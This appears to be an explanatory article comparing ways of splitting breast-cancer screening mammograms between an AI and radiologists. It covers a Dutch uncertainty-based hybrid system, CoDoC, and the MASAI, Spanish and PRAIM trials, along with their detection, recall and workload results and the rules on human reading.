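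With three of the eight measures, some examinations could be handed over to the AI while detection and recall stayed at the level of double reading. The best measure was the entropy of the mean malignancy probability of the most suspicious region. The mean was probably taken over repeated random runs of the network, as in the group's earlier paper, *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024). That study skipped random layers on each run and compared the entropy of the average output with the variance between runs. At the radiologists' level of specificity, the network's sensitivity was 92.1% for all regions. For the most certain half, it was about 97% with either measure, so the variance did no better than the entropy.

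In the *American Journal of Managed Care* interview *Uncertainty Metrics in AI-Assisted Mammograms Screenings* (2025), Verboom said the team had expected that using every suspicious region would work better. Using one region was enough and took less computation.

With only two possible outcomes, deferring when the entropy of the average is high is the same as deferring a middle band of malignancy probabilities. CoDoC also defers particular ranges of scores, and differs from the Dutch system mainly in how it chooses them. CoDoC compares the AI and the clinicians at every score, while the Dutch system uses the radiologists' record only to check the overall result.

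### What the Dutch system would have changed

Radiologists would have read 61.9% of the examinations and the AI would have decided the other 38.1%. Per 1,000 examinations, the recall rate was 23.6, compared with 23.9 under double reading, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6, compared with 6.7. Some news reports wrongly print these rates as percentages. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, for example, gives a recall rate of 23.6% instead of 2.36%.

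The AI alone would have needed 52.8 recalls per 1,000 to match the radiologists' cancer detection, more than twice as many as the radiologists needed. Verboom told AJMC that this model was weaker than the best available, so a better one might be able to take over more of the work.

The AI separated cancers from healthy cases better when it was certain, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 when it was uncertain. Some of this gap comes from the measure itself, which classifies an examination as certain when its malignancy probability is close to 0 or 1. The comparison with radiologists is more useful. At the same specificity, the AI caught 85.4% of the cancers in the certain group and double reading caught 88.9%, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the uncertain group, the AI did worse than the radiologists.

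Only one cancer found at screening would have been missed because the AI was certain. The patient was a 52-year-old woman with small calcium deposits in her right breast. The first radiologist saw nothing suspicious, but the second did, and arbitration led to a recall. She had ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. The AI gave her a malignancy score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57. If that entropy is in bits, it corresponds to an average malignancy probability of about 13%, so the AI could be classed as certain without having practically ruled out cancer. RSNA also shows two invasive cancers that the AI alone would have missed, but their uncertainties of 0.86 and 0.98 were high enough to send both women's images to radiologists.

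The researchers also tested a simpler scheme with no uncertainty estimate, in which radiologists read only the examinations with the highest malignancy scores. To maintain detection and recall, radiologists would have had to read 91.1% of all examinations. But the AI can only clear women in this scheme, whereas in the hybrid system it can also recall them, and any cancers it finds that radiologists missed make up for those it clears by mistake. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the hybrid system's saving came from measuring uncertainty.

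The saving in time may also be smaller than 38%, because the examinations left to radiologists may take longer to read. Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about, which were more often from women with dense breasts. The study didn't measure reading time. All its images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines.

This study was retrospective, like the CoDoC tests. Both combined the AI's output with decisions that radiologists had made years earlier, when they were reading every case, so neither could show how radiologists would behave if they received only the deferred cases.

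### Routing by risk

Prospective trials have tested sending examinations to radiologists based on how likely cancer is, rather than how uncertain the AI is. An examination with a 95% probability of cancer is high-risk but not very uncertain, so radiologists would give it the most attention under the trials' approach, but the AI would decide it if only uncertain cases went to radiologists.

*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* explored using AI risk scores from 1 to 10 to decide which mammograms radiologists should read, based on 122,969 past Norwegian examinations. Automatically clearing examinations with scores of 1 to 5 would have halved radiologists' reading and lowered the share of examinations with a detected cancer from 0.61% to 0.60%. Clearing those with scores of 1 to 9 would have lowered it to 0.53%, a loss of about one in eight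 detected cancers.

The largest trial is the Swedish MASAI study, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read the examinations the AI scored 1 to 9 and two read those it scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. A Spanish trial with 31,301 women let the AI clear low-risk examinations with no human reader, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The table compares these rules with the Dutch system.

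| AI's assessment | Dutch hybrid | MASAI | Spanish trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly low risk | AI clears | One radiologist | AI clears |
| Unclear | Two radiologists | One or two, depending on the score | Two radiologists, unless scored low-risk |
| Clearly high risk | AI recalls | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final MASAI results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial had set 1.20 as the highest acceptable ratio, so the result rules out a large increase. The confidence interval also includes 1, which would mean no change, so the result does not establish the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline.

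The evidence for better detection is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, the number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. The AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious findings, so the trial can't separate the effect of routing from that of this help.

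In the Spanish trial, radiologists also double-read every examination in the usual way, according to an abstract published by the French Institut national du cancer. They could therefore still catch a cancer that the AI had cleared. The AI strategy required 63.6% less work from radiologists, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. The trial is the more direct evidence for letting an AI decide some cases alone, but only for clearing women, not for recalling them.

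Routing by risk may also help radiologists detect cancer. Gommers cites evidence that they catch a larger share of cancers when cancers are more common among the images they read, and removing low-risk examinations makes cancers more common. The Dutch system would not have this effect, since cancers were less common among uncertain examinations (8.6 per 1,000) than among certain ones (9.8 per 1,000). Routing by uncertainty may therefore not bring the benefits seen in the two trials.

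A German study called PRAIM came closer to using the AI's certainty in practice. Between July 2021 and February 2023, twelve screening units used an AI that labelled examinations as normal when its confidence was high. It also alerted radiologists if they cleared an examination it had rated as suspicious, but a radiologist still made every decision. Gommers describes the results as promising, though radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the examinations read with and without it may have differed.

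### Rules on human reading

European Commission guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The United States has no national screening programme, and most of its guidelines assume a single radiologist. In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every examination, and first author Jessie Gommers told ScienceBlog that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI.

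CoDoC with double reading seems unlikely to fit emerging British guidelines on using AI in place of the second reader, although Dvijotham and colleagues say it would. With an average of 0.7 readings per woman, about two-thirds of women would have no human reader, whereas replacing only the second reader would leave one for every woman. In tuberculosis screening, AI products already decide some cases alone, although some countries require a radiologist to be present when the X-ray is taken.

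RSNA quotes Verboom as saying that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Under the Dutch system, the AI alone would have made 19% of the recalls, and Verboom told AJMC that such a recall is harder to explain to the woman. The Dutch researchers suggest that radiologists could review these recalls, so that the AI decides alone only when it is certain that the risk is low. Radiologists would then read about 4.5 more examinations per 1,000, so their workload would still fall by nearly as much.

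The Dutch programme plans to introduce AI in 2028. Verboom's team is planning a prospective study of its approach, and Gommers describes a proposed randomised trial, aiREAD II, of new reading strategies in everyday screening.
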